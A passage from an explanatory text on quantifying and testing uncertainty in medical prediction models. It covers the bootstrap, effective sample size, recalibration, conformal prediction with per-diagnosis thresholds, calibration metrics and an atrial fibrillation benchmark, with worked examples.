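Both methods miss any error that all the networks share. If every training recording came from one brand of sensor, or if doctors routinely mislabelled one condition, five networks trained on those data would probably all make the same mistake. Disagreement can also fade as networks grow, so that the epistemic part of the uncertainty shrinks towards zero even though the model may have no more information about the patient. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) describe this as epistemic collapse in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*.

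### Can the two parts be told apart?

For a diagnosis, developers usually split the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts using entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread. A 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain one has 0. If two networks both give a patient a 50% chance of disease, the average prediction is also 50%. All three predictions have an entropy of 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If one network gives 10% and the other 90%, the average is still 50% and its entropy is still 1 bit, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. Developers attribute the remaining 0.53 bits to disagreement between the networks and count it as epistemic. A display that shows only the average prediction would show 50% in both cases.

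Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied the entropy split to twelve methods, including dropout and ensembles, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For every method, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means that both estimates rank the images in exactly the same order.

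The two estimates should correlate somewhat, because ambiguous images were also rarer in the training data and a network should be unsure about them for both reasons. But Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. They found a correlation of only 0.15 when they took the two estimates from different methods, using distance from the training images for epistemic uncertainty and the probabilities of an ordinary network for aleatoric uncertainty. However, the distance measure had been tuned to one level of image corruption, and its advantage over other methods disappeared at the next level up.

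The evidence from medical images is more mixed. Christensen and colleagues tested 19 combinations of methods on lung nodules, throat tumours and photographs of the retina. Several doctors had outlined the structures in each image, so the team could check whether aleatoric estimates were high where the doctors disagreed. They also checked whether epistemic estimates identified unfamiliar kinds of images. In most cases, the estimate expected to suit the task worked better than the other. But except in ensembles, success at identifying unfamiliar images also depended on how the developers had modelled aleatoric uncertainty, which should not have mattered if the two kinds of uncertainty were separate. Ensembles of five networks performed best overall.

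In the glioma study, splitting the uncertainty did not consistently detect errors better than using the total. A developer who wants to flag doubtful predictions can therefore start with the total, and use the split only after showing that it helps on their task.

### Refitting a risk model

Risk models built from a table of patient characteristics are usually quick to fit, so developers can rebuild them hundreds of times. In the bootstrap, they create a new dataset of the original size by drawing patients at random from the development data, allowing repeats, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. They build a new model from this dataset, repeating every step that depended on the data, such as selecting predictors, and use it to predict the risk for the patient in question. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the predicted risks forms the uncertainty interval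 for that patient.

Riley and colleagues recommend the bootstrap because it works with any type of model, from regression to deep learning. For a plain regression model, a simpler option is to use standard formulas to calculate the interval from the uncertainty in the coefficients. With either approach, the original model must already be well calibrated, or the interval will describe the variation in an inaccurate prediction.

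A clinic cannot run the bootstrap itself because it doesn't have the development data. The developers must save the refitted models and supply them with the main one, so that the software can run them all for each new patient. When only the main model is available, Riley and colleagues suggest using a study that has tested it on other patients. In one such study, of breast cancer recurrence within five years, the 95% confidence interval for the actual recurrence rate among patients with a predicted risk of 80% was 78% to 100%. This interval is less personal because it is the same for everyone with that predicted risk.

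Effective sample size expresses the same instability as a number of people. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, proposed it for regression models, and Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, extended it to machine learning. They ask how many patients just like this one a doctor would have to observe to estimate the risk equally precisely. If the risk is *p*, the share of events among N such patients has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/N. Setting this equal to the variance of the model's prediction and solving for N gives

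N = *p*(1 − *p*) / variance of the predicted risk.

For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, N is 0.16/0.0016, or 100 patients, if the refitted models' predictions have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the standard deviation is 10 points, N is 16. The heart-attack patient whose predicted risk of 24% had an interval from 8% to 58% would have an effective sample size of about 12, if we take the interval to be four standard deviations wide, even though the model was trained on 500 people.

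Thomassen and colleagues fitted five types of model to 23,034 American heart-attack patients, using the same candidate predictors to estimate the risk of death within 30 days. On patients from other countries, all five had C statistics of 0.82 or 0.83. Their effective sample sizes were very different:

| Model | Median effective sample size | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 |
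| Elastic net (regression with shrunken coefficients) | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost (a sequence of decision trees) | 353 | 3 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 942 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 | 1,643 |

At least three-quarters of the random forest's predictions were based on the equivalent of six patients or fewer. But the team ran the forest on default settings to save computing time, so tuning might have made it more stable.

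The high effective sample sizes for logistic regression also need careful interpretation. A regression equation uses every patient to estimate each coefficient, so its predictions stay steady from sample to sample even if the equation has the wrong form. Effective sample size assumes the form is right, and which patients count as similar also depends on the model. Thomassen and colleagues imagine a clinician telling a patient that a prediction is based on a certain number of people of similar age and with similar illnesses, and the patient asking whether any of them were women.

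Ordinary resampling can give the wrong effective sample size for machine learning models. In simulations where Thomassen and colleagues could work out the true values, its estimates were much too high for random forests and too low for neural networks. A parametric bootstrap, which keeps the original patients' characteristics and generates new outcomes from the fitted model, did better. For example, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has the event in about a fifth of the new datasets. The team used 200 repetitions.

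Neither version covers the choice of model or the differences between hospitals, which caused most of the spread in the ovarian cancer study by Barreñada and colleagues.

### Correcting a finished model

Modern networks are often too confident. Developers can correct this without retraining by comparing the model's outputs with what happened to patients in a calibration set.

Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before softmax turns them into probabilities. Developers choose the T that makes the calibration patients' actual diagnoses most probable. For a yes/no question, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root. A probability of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1), and 99% becomes about 91%. The ranking of the diagnoses, including the top one, stays the same.

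For a blood-pressure network with two outputs, the equivalent step multiplies every variance by T. The best T is the average ratio of squared error to predicted variance across the calibration patients. If T is 2.25, a predicted standard deviation of 3 mmHg becomes 4.5 mmHg, and for the patient with an estimate of 146 mmHg, the probability of a pressure above 140 falls from 98% to 91%.

Temperature scaling adjusts every prediction with a single number, so it cannot correct a model that is overconfident at high risks and underconfident at low ones. Isotonic regression can, because it replaces each predicted probability with the frequency observed among calibration patients with similar predictions, while ensuring that a higher prediction never gets a lower corrected probability. Suppose there are 100 calibration patients at each of the predictions 10%, 20% and 30%, and 8, 25 and 19 of them,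 respectively, are ill. Because the frequency drops from 25% to 19%, the method merges those two groups and gives both a probability of 22%. Isotonic regression needs more calibration patients than temperature scaling because it estimates many probabilities instead of one number, and patients who receive the same corrected probability can no longer be ranked by risk.

Both corrections take little computation, but they make the same change for all patients with the same output. If a model predicts 20% for a group of men whose true rate is 10% and for an equal number of women whose true rate is 30%, the prediction is right on average, so neither method changes it. A corrected output also reflects only the sources of uncertainty that the original model captured, as Bench and colleagues note.

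Venn-Abers prediction adapts isotonic regression to show how much the correction depends on the calibration data. The software adds the new patient to the calibration set twice, once as ill and once as healthy, and fits the step function each time. This gives two probabilities, which are the ends of a range. The range is wide where calibration patients are scarce, because the added patient hardly affects the fit only where there are many others.

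### A list of diagnoses that contains the right one

Conformal prediction also starts from a finished model and a calibration set, but it produces a list of diagnoses or a range of values. The usual version is split conformal prediction, in which the calibration patients are separate from the training patients. The developer first chooses the acceptable error rate, α, and then follows four steps:

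1. Choose a score that is high when a diagnosis fits the patient poorly. A common choice is one minus the model's probability for that diagnosis.
2. Calculate the score of the true diagnosis for each of the *n* calibration patients.
3. Sort these scores and take the *k*th smallest as the threshold, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

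With 99 calibration patients and an error rate of 10%, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest calibration score. Exchangeability means that the new patient and the 99 calibration patients are equally likely to have come in any order. The unknown score of the new patient's true diagnosis is therefore equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores, and it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If it is, it is no higher than the threshold, so the true diagnosis is on the list.

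The argument holds however poor the model is and whatever distribution the scores follow. A poor model gets the same coverage, but with longer lists. If no two scores are equal, coverage also cannot exceed the target by more than 1/(*n* + 1), so here it lies between 90% and 91%.

Suppose a model considers three explanations for a patient's headache: migraine, tension headache and bleeding in the head. The 90th smallest calibration score is 0.80.

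| Diagnosis | Model's probability | Score | On the list with a threshold of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine | 0.70 | 0.30 | yes |
| Tension headache | 0.22 | 0.78 | yes |
| Haemorrhage | 0.08 | 0.92 | no |

The list leaves out the diagnosis that could kill the patient, although the model gives it a probability of 8%. The method allows this because it guarantees only that the list will include the true diagnosis for 90% of patients overall. If 3% of headache patients have a haemorrhage, a system could leave haemorrhage off every list and still reach 90%, provided it included the true diagnosis for about 93% of the other patients.

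### A separate threshold for haemorrhage

The remedy is to calibrate each diagnosis separately. Chakraborti and colleagues describe the general technique, Mondrian conformal prediction, for groups such as age bands, but here patients are grouped by their true diagnosis. The developer takes only the calibration patients who had a haemorrhage, sorts their haemorrhage scores and finds a threshold, then does the same for migraine and tension headache. The method works without knowing the new patient's diagnosis, because the software compares the score for each candidate diagnosis with that diagnosis's own threshold.

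Haemorrhages are often hard for a model to recognise, so their scores tend to be high. Suppose the thresholds are 0.75 for migraine, 0.85 for tension headache and 0.95 for haemorrhage. The patient's haemorrhage score of 0.92 is now below the threshold, and all three diagnoses are on the list. With an error rate of 5%, haemorrhage is now guaranteed to be on the list for at least 95% of patients who have one. But it will also be on the list for every other patient for whom the model gives haemorrhage a probability of 5% or more, and many of them will have nothing worse than a migraine.

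Separate calibration also needs enough cases of the rare diagnosis. The threshold is the *k*th smallest of *n* scores, so *k* cannot be larger than *n*. With 18 haemorrhages and an error rate of 5%, *k* is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there is no 19th score. Haemorrhage must then go on every list to keep the guarantee. With 19 cases, *k* is 20 × 0.95 = 19, and the threshold is the highest score. In general, *n* must be at least 1/α − 1, which is 9 cases for an error rate of 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. If one headache patient in 100 had a haemorrhage, a hospital would need about 9,900 calibration patients to collect 99 cases, and three times as many for separate guarantees in three age bands.

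A calibration set that only just meets these minimums can still give an unreliable threshold, because the guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as over patients. A hospital has only one calibration set, which may by chance contain unusually easy cases and so make the threshold too low. With 99 calibration patients and a 10% target, a hospital's actual coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points (it follows a beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10, if there are no tied scores). About one calibration set in six would give coverage below 87%. With 999 patients, the standard deviation falls to just under 1 point.

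With 19 haemorrhages and a target miss rate of 5%, the highest of the 19 scores sets the cutoff, so one unusual case can shift it a long way. The chance that the system will miss more than 10% of future haemorrhages, twice the target, is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%.

The guarantee is also an average over patients, so the 90% is not the probability that this patient has migraine or tension headache. Coverage may be lower for some kinds of patient, as the tests in the next section show, and the choice of score affects how much it varies. According to Harris and colleagues, using one minus the probability as the score gives the shortest lists on average but tends to cover too few hard cases and more easy ones than necessary. Other scores spread the errors more evenly but produce longer lists.

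For blood pressure, the simplest score is the size of the error. If the 90th smallest of 99 errors is 20 mmHg, every patient's interval is the estimate plus or minus 20 mmHg, whether the signal was clean or noisy. Dividing each error by the network's σ makes the interval's width depend on σ. If the 90th smallest ratio is 2, a patient with an estimate of 146 mmHg and a σ of 4 gets an interval of 138 to 154, while one with the same estimate and a σ of 12 gets 122 to 170. With quantile regression, the developer moves both ends of the predicted interval outwards by the same amount, or inwards if the original intervals were too wide.

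### Choosing a method for a clinical use

The bootstrap is the natural choice for a risk calculator that uses a dozen facts from a patient's record. Refitting the model takes little computation, and the effective sample size gives doctor and patient a number they can discuss. It also gives developers a reason to prefer one model over another with the same C statistic.

A wearable blood-pressure monitor may have to support decisions at different limits, such as 140 mmHg for one patient and 130 for another. That favours a network with two outputs and a corrected variance, because a full distribution gives the probability of exceeding any limit. A conformal interval gives one range at one level of coverage, but it doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve. It suits a device that only has to show whether a reading is precise enough to use.

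In medical imaging, good evidence supports using a small ensemble when the developers can train the network several times. Dropout is an option when one training run takes weeks or the device has room for only one network, provided the developers check several dropout rates.

A hospital that has bought a model usually cannot retrain it or see the training data, which rules out ensembles and the bootstrap unless the supplier provides them. The hospital can still use temperature scaling, isotonic regression or conformal prediction, since these need only the model's outputs and local patients whose diagnoses are known. With a few hundred such patients, temperature scaling is a safer correction than isotonic regression because it estimates only one number.

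Conformal prediction with separate thresholds is the best method when a doctor wants to know which diagnoses remain possible and one of them is rare and dangerous. Its guarantee for haemorrhages is similar to the sensitivity of a laboratory test, which doctors already know how to use.

Developers can also combine methods, for example by training an ensemble, correcting its probabilities and then building conformal lists from them. They need a separate group of patients for each of the last two steps. If they use the same patients to correct the probabilities and to set the conformal threshold, the model has already been adjusted to fit those patients, and a new patient is no longer exchangeable with them.

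## Testing whether the stated uncertainty is right

An evaluator tests an uncertainty estimate by comparing it with outcomes in patients whose data the developers did not use for training or calibration. The ideal test would judge a single prediction, but the comparison needs a group of patients. The coarsest test pools all patients, and finer tests group them by stated uncertainty or by characteristics such as age. Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, describes a similar sequence of tests and warns that a model can pass one and fail the next.

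### From the overall average to the stated risk

For a yes/no question, the coarsest test compares the average predicted risk with the share of patients who are ill. For a quantity such as blood pressure, the evaluator can check coverage, which is how often the true value falls within the predicted interval. Pernot instead divides each error by its predicted standard deviation, squares the results and averages them. The average should be close to 1. If it is 4, the errors are typically twice as large as the predicted standard deviations imply.

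An average can match because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients one of three risks:

| Stated risk | Patients | Ill | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 40 | 8% | 2 points |
| 30% | 300 | 120 | 40% | 10 points |
| 60% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 5 points |

The average prediction is 26% and 27% of the patients are ill, so the model is about right on average. But it underestimates the risk of the middle group by 10 points, which matters if treatment starts at a risk of 35%.

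A reliability diagram plots these results, with the stated risk along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. When a model's predictions take many different values, the evaluator first sorts them into bins, such as 0% to 10% and 10% to 20%.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of patients in each bin:

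ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |observed frequencyₘ − average predictionₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of patients in bin *m* and N is the total. Here it is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.05.

Even a perfectly calibrated model rarely gets an ECE of zero, because observed frequencies vary by chance. With 100 patients in a bin and a true risk of 20%, the observed frequency will differ from the true risk by about 3 percentage points on average, so ten such bins would give an ECE of about 0.03. The choice of bins also affects the ECE. Harris and colleagues point out that when bins have equal width, a few crowded ones often determine the result. Alternatives include using bins with equal numbers of patients or replacing the bins with a smooth curve.

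Machine-learning papers often calculate the ECE from the model's confidence in its chosen answer instead of the risk of disease. A patient given a 10% risk then goes into the same bin as one given a 90% risk, since the model is 90% confident in both answers. Suppose 80 of 100 patients given a 90% risk are ill, and none of 100 patients given a 10% risk are. The model is right for 180 of the 200 patients, or 90%, which matches its confidence. This version of the ECE is therefore zero, although every stated risk is 10 percentage points too high.

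*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) gives an extreme example of perfect discrimination with poor calibration. Eniolade trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease using the records of 279 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India, then used the records of 60 more to correct the probabilities and tested the results on another 61. All five models had an AUROC of 1.00, but the logistic regression had an ECE of 0.345 and, at the usual cutoff, correctly classified only 39% of the patients without the disease.

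Isotonic regression cut that ECE to 0.022. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to a model's scores, was less dependable. It helped the logistic regression but raised the ECE of a support vector machine from 0.031 to 0.307. Eniolade suggests that this model's scores did not rise steadily with the true risk, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 1.00, which requires a perfect ranking. Neither correction improved on the original ECE of 0.016 for a fifth model, naive Bayes. Developers therefore need to test a model again after correcting it.

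These figures are rough because there were only 61 test patients. The 95% interval for the corrected logistic regression's ECE ran from 0.002 to 0.050. Its conformal lists contained the right answer for 80% of test patients, against a target of 90%. Eniolade attributes the shortfall to poor calibration, but the conformal guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is. With this few patients, chance would produce a shortfall this large roughly one time in 20, and testing five models made it more likely that at least one would fall this short.

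### Sharpness and proper scoring rules

A model that gives every patient the average rate of disease is well calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide whom to treat. Evaluators therefore also measure sharpness, which is how precise the predictions are. For intervals, they usually measure the average width, and narrower intervals are better only if their coverage is right.

A proper scoring rule measures calibration and sharpness together. It gives each prediction a penalty once the outcome is known, and the lowest average penalty comes from stating the true probability. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. For patients with a true risk of 15%, predicting 15% gives an average penalty of 0.15 × 0.85² + 0.85 × 0.15² = 0.1275, while predicting 20% gives 0.13.

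Sinaga and Nair (2025), in *Calibration Meets Reality*, note that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration error is the average squared gap between stated and observed risk. Resolution measures how well the model separates patients into groups with different rates of disease. Uncertainty depends only on how common the disease is. Sinaga and Nair also mistakenly describe a score of 0 as perfect calibration. A model scores 0 only if it predicts every outcome with certainty and is always right. If every patient has a true risk of 20% and the model states 20%, calibration is perfect but the score is 0.16.

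The logarithmic score, or negative log-likelihood, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a model gives a 1% probability to a disease the patient has, the logarithmic penalty is 4.6, while the Brier penalty is never more than 1.

For blood pressure, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole predicted distribution with the true value and gives a penalty in mmHg. For the patient with an estimate of 146, if the true pressure is 150, the penalty is 2.6 with a stated standard deviation of 3 and 3.9 with one of 15, so the narrower distribution scores better. If the true pressure is 166, the penalties are 18.3 and 12.8, so the wider one does.

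### One stated risk, two groups of patients

Now suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 20%, and 200 of them are ill. The overall average is right and the ECE is zero. But 200 of the patients have diabetes, and the rates are different:

| Group | Patients | Stated risk | Ill | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without diabetes | 800 | 20% | 120 | 15% |
| With diabetes | 200 | 20% | 80 | 40% |
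| Everyone | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 20% |

If treatment starts at a predicted risk of 25%, no one qualifies, including the 80 people with diabetes who are ill. A test that uses only the predictions and outcomes can't reveal this problem because all 1,000 predictions are the same, so the evaluator also has to know who has diabetes.

The Brier score is 0.160. A model that predicted 15% and 40% would score 0.150, because its resolution would be 0.010 instead of zero. An error of 20 points for a fifth of the patients therefore changes the score by only 0.01. Without the better model for comparison, an evaluator would have no reason to suspect a problem from a score of 0.160.

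Pernot calls calibration at each level of stated uncertainty "consistency" and calibration across inputs, such as patient characteristics, "adaptivity". An example from chemistry shows why both need testing. Pernot examined a neural network's predictions of the energies of 13,885 molecules after isotonic regression had corrected the stated uncertainties. The average squared ratio of error to stated uncertainty was 0.96, close to the ideal of 1, and it stayed near 1 at most levels of stated uncertainty. But when Pernot sorted the molecules by mass, he found that the stated uncertainties were too large for light molecules and slightly too small for heavy ones.

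Testing by patient characteristics needs enough patients in each group. If the true risk is 20%, 80 or more of 200 diabetic patients would almost never be ill by chance, but 4 or more of 10 would be about one time in eight. Pernot recommends at least 100 data points per group when checking stated standard deviations, and finds that reliable results can take 1,000 if very large errors are fairly common.

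### Why one outcome is not enough

A single patient's outcome is almost no evidence of whether the stated risk was right. Whether a patient with a stated risk of 20% turns out to be ill or stays healthy, the true risk could have been 20%, 40% or 90%. Zhao and Ermon (2021), in *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions*, explain that estimating a probability from frequencies takes several identical cases, and two patients are never identical. Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, say that with one observation per case it may be impossible even to define the probability of an error. This is close to Stern's argument that a patient may have no single true risk.

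For some quantities, repeated measurements let an evaluator test the intervals for a single patient. If a wearable sensor takes 400 readings from a patient who also has an arterial line, the evaluator can calculate coverage, the share of that patient's intervals that contain the arterial measurement. This is still a group test, because it describes the patient's readings during those hours and not any one reading. It can't be done for a diagnosis, which a patient either has or does not have.

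A method might guarantee the right coverage for each individual, even though nobody could check it. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) consider a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure and gives a 95% interval. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average, so the intervals could in principle be wrong for every patient under 25, which a guarantee for each individual would rule out.

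Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can offer such a guarantee without assumptions about how the data are distributed. Barber and colleagues restate the result as showing that any method that did so would have to give intervals of infinite average length. This applies to almost every patient whose recorded data include continuous measurements, because the calibration set then essentially never contains anyone with exactly the same data. Without assumptions, similar patients' outcomes need not resemble this patient's, because the relationship between the data and the outcome could jump at exactly these values. To allow for every possible jump, an interval for blood pressure would have to include every possible blood pressure.

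Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, however the group is defined. A crude way to achieve this is to widen the intervals until they miss only 0.5% of patients overall, or 5 in every 1,000. Even if all 5 belong to the same group of 100, that group still has 95% coverage. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, the intervals must grow from 31 mmHg wide to 45. Extending the guarantee to groups that make up 1% of the population would mean missing only 0.05% of patients. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better than this crude approach.

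*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes similar limits for averages and medians. The limit for averages matters for diagnosis because, when the outcome is 1 or 0, the average outcome among patients with the same data is their risk. For medians, *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) proves that finding a range for the median outcome among patients with the same data is as hard as finding a range for the next patient's outcome.

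These theorems rule out a guarantee that holds whatever the data are like, though individual estimates may still be right. Some methods approach the right coverage for each individual as the data grow, provided that outcomes change smoothly with age and the other measurements. Guarantees also remain possible for a limited set of groups chosen in advance, such as age bands or patients within a set distance of one another.

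### Groups that an evaluator can check

Group-wise calibration applies the ordinary tests separately to groups such as men and women, or patients from different hospitals. It is easy to explain and would have exposed the error for patients with diabetes. But someone has to choose the groups, and checking one characteristic at a time can miss errors that affect a combination. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 20%, with 250 in each of these categories:

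| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 10% ill | 30% ill | 20% ill |
| 60 and over | 30% ill | 10% ill | 20% ill |
| All ages | 20% ill | 20% ill | 20% ill |

The model passes when checked separately by sex and by age, but it is wrong by 10 points for every combination of sex and age.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires a model to be calibrated in every group from a large collection, and the groups can overlap. For every group and every level of stated risk, the observed frequency must be within a chosen margin of the prediction. Developers can work towards this by repeatedly searching for a group and a risk level where the gap exceeds this margin, then shifting those predictions to match the observed frequency. In the example, the software would find the women under 60, lower their predicted risk to 10%, and then correct the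 other three categories. Each correction reduces the average squared error, so the process eventually stops.

With a few dozen groups, the software can check each one. The original proposal went further and covered any group that a computation of limited size could pick out. Luo and colleagues object that it has no practical algorithm for so many groups. The amount of data also limits how small a group can be, because each group needs enough patients at each level of risk. Multicalibration gives no information about an individual beyond the groups they belong to.

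Luo and colleagues avoid choosing groups in advance by building one around each patient. Their local calibration error compares the model's confidence with how often it was right, but gives more weight to similar cases:

local error at *x* = |Σ kᵢ (confidenceᵢ − correctᵢ)| / Σ kᵢ.

The sum covers test cases in the same confidence bin as case *x*. Correctᵢ is 1 if the model was right about case *i* and 0 if it was wrong, and the weight kᵢ shrinks as case *i* becomes less like *x*. Luo and colleagues measure similarity by comparing features that a neural network extracts from the data, because comparing two images pixel by pixel is a poor measure of how alike they are.

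For example, suppose a model was 80% confident in each of four cases. Two closely resemble the new patient and have a weight of 1, and the model was right about one of them. The other two are very different and have a weight of 0.1, and the model was right about both. Overall, the model was right 75% of the time, so the ordinary gap is 5 points. The local error is |−0.2 + 0.8 − 0.02 − 0.02| / 2.2, or about 25 points. A real calculation would need many more cases.

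A setting called the bandwidth controls how quickly the weights shrink. If it is very wide, every case counts equally and the local error equals the ordinary gap for the bin. If it is very narrow, only the case itself counts, and chance determines the result. Luo and colleagues therefore choose a value in between.

Luo and colleagues tested an image classifier on ImageNet. In the confidence bin with the best overall calibration, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.0061, but the average local error, measured over similar images, was 0.0411. The classifier was overconfident about some clusters of similar images and underconfident about others, and these errors cancelled out in the overall gap. Luo and colleagues also use the same weights to correct a model, by replacing its confidence in each case with its accuracy on similar cases. They report that this improved calibration within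 sensitive groups, such as racial groups, without anyone having to specify the groups.

The result depends on which patients the network represents as similar. If its features don't reflect a loose sensor or a rare disease, the local group will mix patients who should be separate, as the ordinary bins did with diabetes. Local calibration is a good way to look for unexpected problems, but evaluators should still check the groups they have reason to worry about.

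### Eight methods for detecting atrial fibrillation

Bench and colleagues compared eight ways of producing or correcting uncertainty estimates on wearable-style pulse recordings. The methods were a single network that outputs its own uncertainty, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles of five networks, quantile regression, conformal prediction, Venn-Abers prediction, temperature scaling and isotonic regression. They applied the methods that suited each task to two network designs, the fairly simple AlexNet and the larger ResNet.

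The atrial fibrillation data came from a wrist sensor worn by 175 people. Bench and colleagues divided the recordings so that nobody appeared in both the training and test sets. They calculated the ECE from the network's confidence in its answer, using 15 bins. The table gives the result for all test recordings, and then separately for recordings labelled as having no atrial fibrillation (AF) and those labelled as having it:

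| Method | AlexNet, all | AlexNet, no AF | AlexNet, AF | ResNet, all | ResNet, no AF | ResNet, AF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.122 | 0.102 | 0.158 | 0.098 | 0.042 | 0.193 |
| Dropout | 0.071 | 0.023 | 0.222 | 0.087 | 0.060 | 0.139 |
| Ensemble | 0.076 | 0.026 | 0.237 | 0.074 | 0.013 | 0.186 |
| Dropout, temperature scaling | 0.068 | 0.150 | 0.103 | 0.078 | 0.090 | 0.116 |
| Dropout, isotonic regression | 0.048 | 0.229 | 0.338 | 0.055 | 0.207 | 0.288 |
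| Ensemble, temperature scaling | 0.081 | 0.162 | 0.099 | 0.075 | 0.127 | 0.083 |
| Ensemble, isotonic regression | 0.062 | 0.238 | 0.346 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 0.264 |
| Venn-Abers | 0.055 | 0.245 | 0.295 | 0.055 | 0.209 | 0.247 |

Across all recordings, isotonic regression gave the lowest errors. It cut the ECE of AlexNet with dropout from 0.071 to 0.048 and improved the logarithmic score from 0.880 to 0.734. The networks were overconfident before correction and somewhat underconfident after it. Changing how the bins were formed made little difference to the ranking.

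All 16 combinations had worse logarithmic scores, from 0.682 to 1.169, than a model that gave every recording a 38% probability of AF. That model would score about 0.66, assuming natural logarithms, and have an ECE below 0.01, because about 38% of both the training and test recordings carried the AF label. The networks' AUROCs show that they did pick up useful information, but their confident mistakes worsened the score more than their correct answers improved it. Correcting the probabilities using other people's recordings did not fully remove the problem.

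One metric, the uncertainty calibration error, reversed the ranking. Ensembles did best on it, and every correction made the results much worse. The metric compares how often the model is wrong with the entropy of its predictions, but Bench and colleagues point out that these are different kinds of quantity. If a model is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, its error rate is 10%. Its entropy is 0.47 bits, which the metric halves to about 0.23 for a yes/no question, so a perfectly calibrated prediction appears to be off by 13 points. Harris and colleagues cite simulations in which predictions that were calibrated by design also failed this test, so the metric is a poor basis for choosing a method.

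### Calibration among patients who turn out to be ill

The results look alarming when separated by true diagnosis. For AlexNet with dropout, isotonic regression raised the ECE from 0.023 to 0.229 for recordings without AF and from 0.222 to 0.338 for recordings with AF. Bench and colleagues conclude that the corrections favour reliability over the whole test set at the expense of reliability within each diagnosis. They suggest that a method with worse overall reliability but better results by diagnosis may be preferable in the clinic.

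A perfectly calibrated model can look miscalibrated when patients are grouped by their actual outcome. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 70% risk of being ill, and 70 of them are ill. The model is perfectly calibrated. Among the 70 who are ill, the observed frequency is 100%, so the stated risk looks 30 points too low. Among the 30 who are healthy, the observed frequency is zero, so the same stated risk looks 70 points too high.

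Now suppose the model originally gave these 100 patients a risk of 95%, and a developer corrected it to 70%:

| Stated risk | Gap, all 100 | Gap, the 70 who are ill | Gap, the 30 who are healthy | Average gap by diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, before correction | 25 points | 5 points | 95 points | 32 points |
| 70%, after correction | 0 | 30 points | 70 points | 42 points |

The correction is exactly right, yet the average gap by diagnosis rises from 32 points to 42. Sorting patients by diagnosis groups them by the outcome the model predicts, so only a model that gave a 100% risk to everyone who is ill and 0% to everyone who is healthy would have no gap. The higher ECEs by diagnosis are therefore not evidence that isotonic regression made the probabilities less trustworthy. Bench and colleagues used an average of those ECEs to choose between methods, but it is not a sound basis for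 that choice.

Results by true diagnosis are still useful for other questions, such as how many cases a system misses, which is why the separate conformal thresholds for haemorrhage make sense. At a cutoff of 50%, AlexNet with dropout recognised 54% of AF recordings before isotonic regression and 36% afterwards. A lower cutoff could recover some of the lost recordings, but probably not all. With specificity (the share of recordings without AF classified correctly) held above 80%, sensitivity fell from 64% to 43%, likely because isotonic regression gives many recordings the same probability and so leaves fewer cutoffs to choose from. The AlexNet ensemble's sensitivity stayed at 69% under the same specificity limit.

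To test calibration, evaluators should group predictions by what the clinician knows when the model makes them. For a pulse sensor, this could include the patient's age, signal quality, device type and whether the patient is moving. Harris and colleagues suggest grouping by signal quality for blood pressure, and this would work equally well for atrial fibrillation (AF). The clinician also knows the model's answer, so evaluators can check how often the model is right when it reports AF.

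The atrial fibrillation (AF) test set had too few people to divide into many such groups. Its 15,377 recordings came from only 24 people, 19 with AF and 5 without. The five without AF contributed 9,580 recordings, or about 1,900 each. Recordings from the same person resemble one another, so one person with an unusual pulse could noticeably shift the results. The drop in ECE from 0.071 to 0.048 may not hold for another 24 people.

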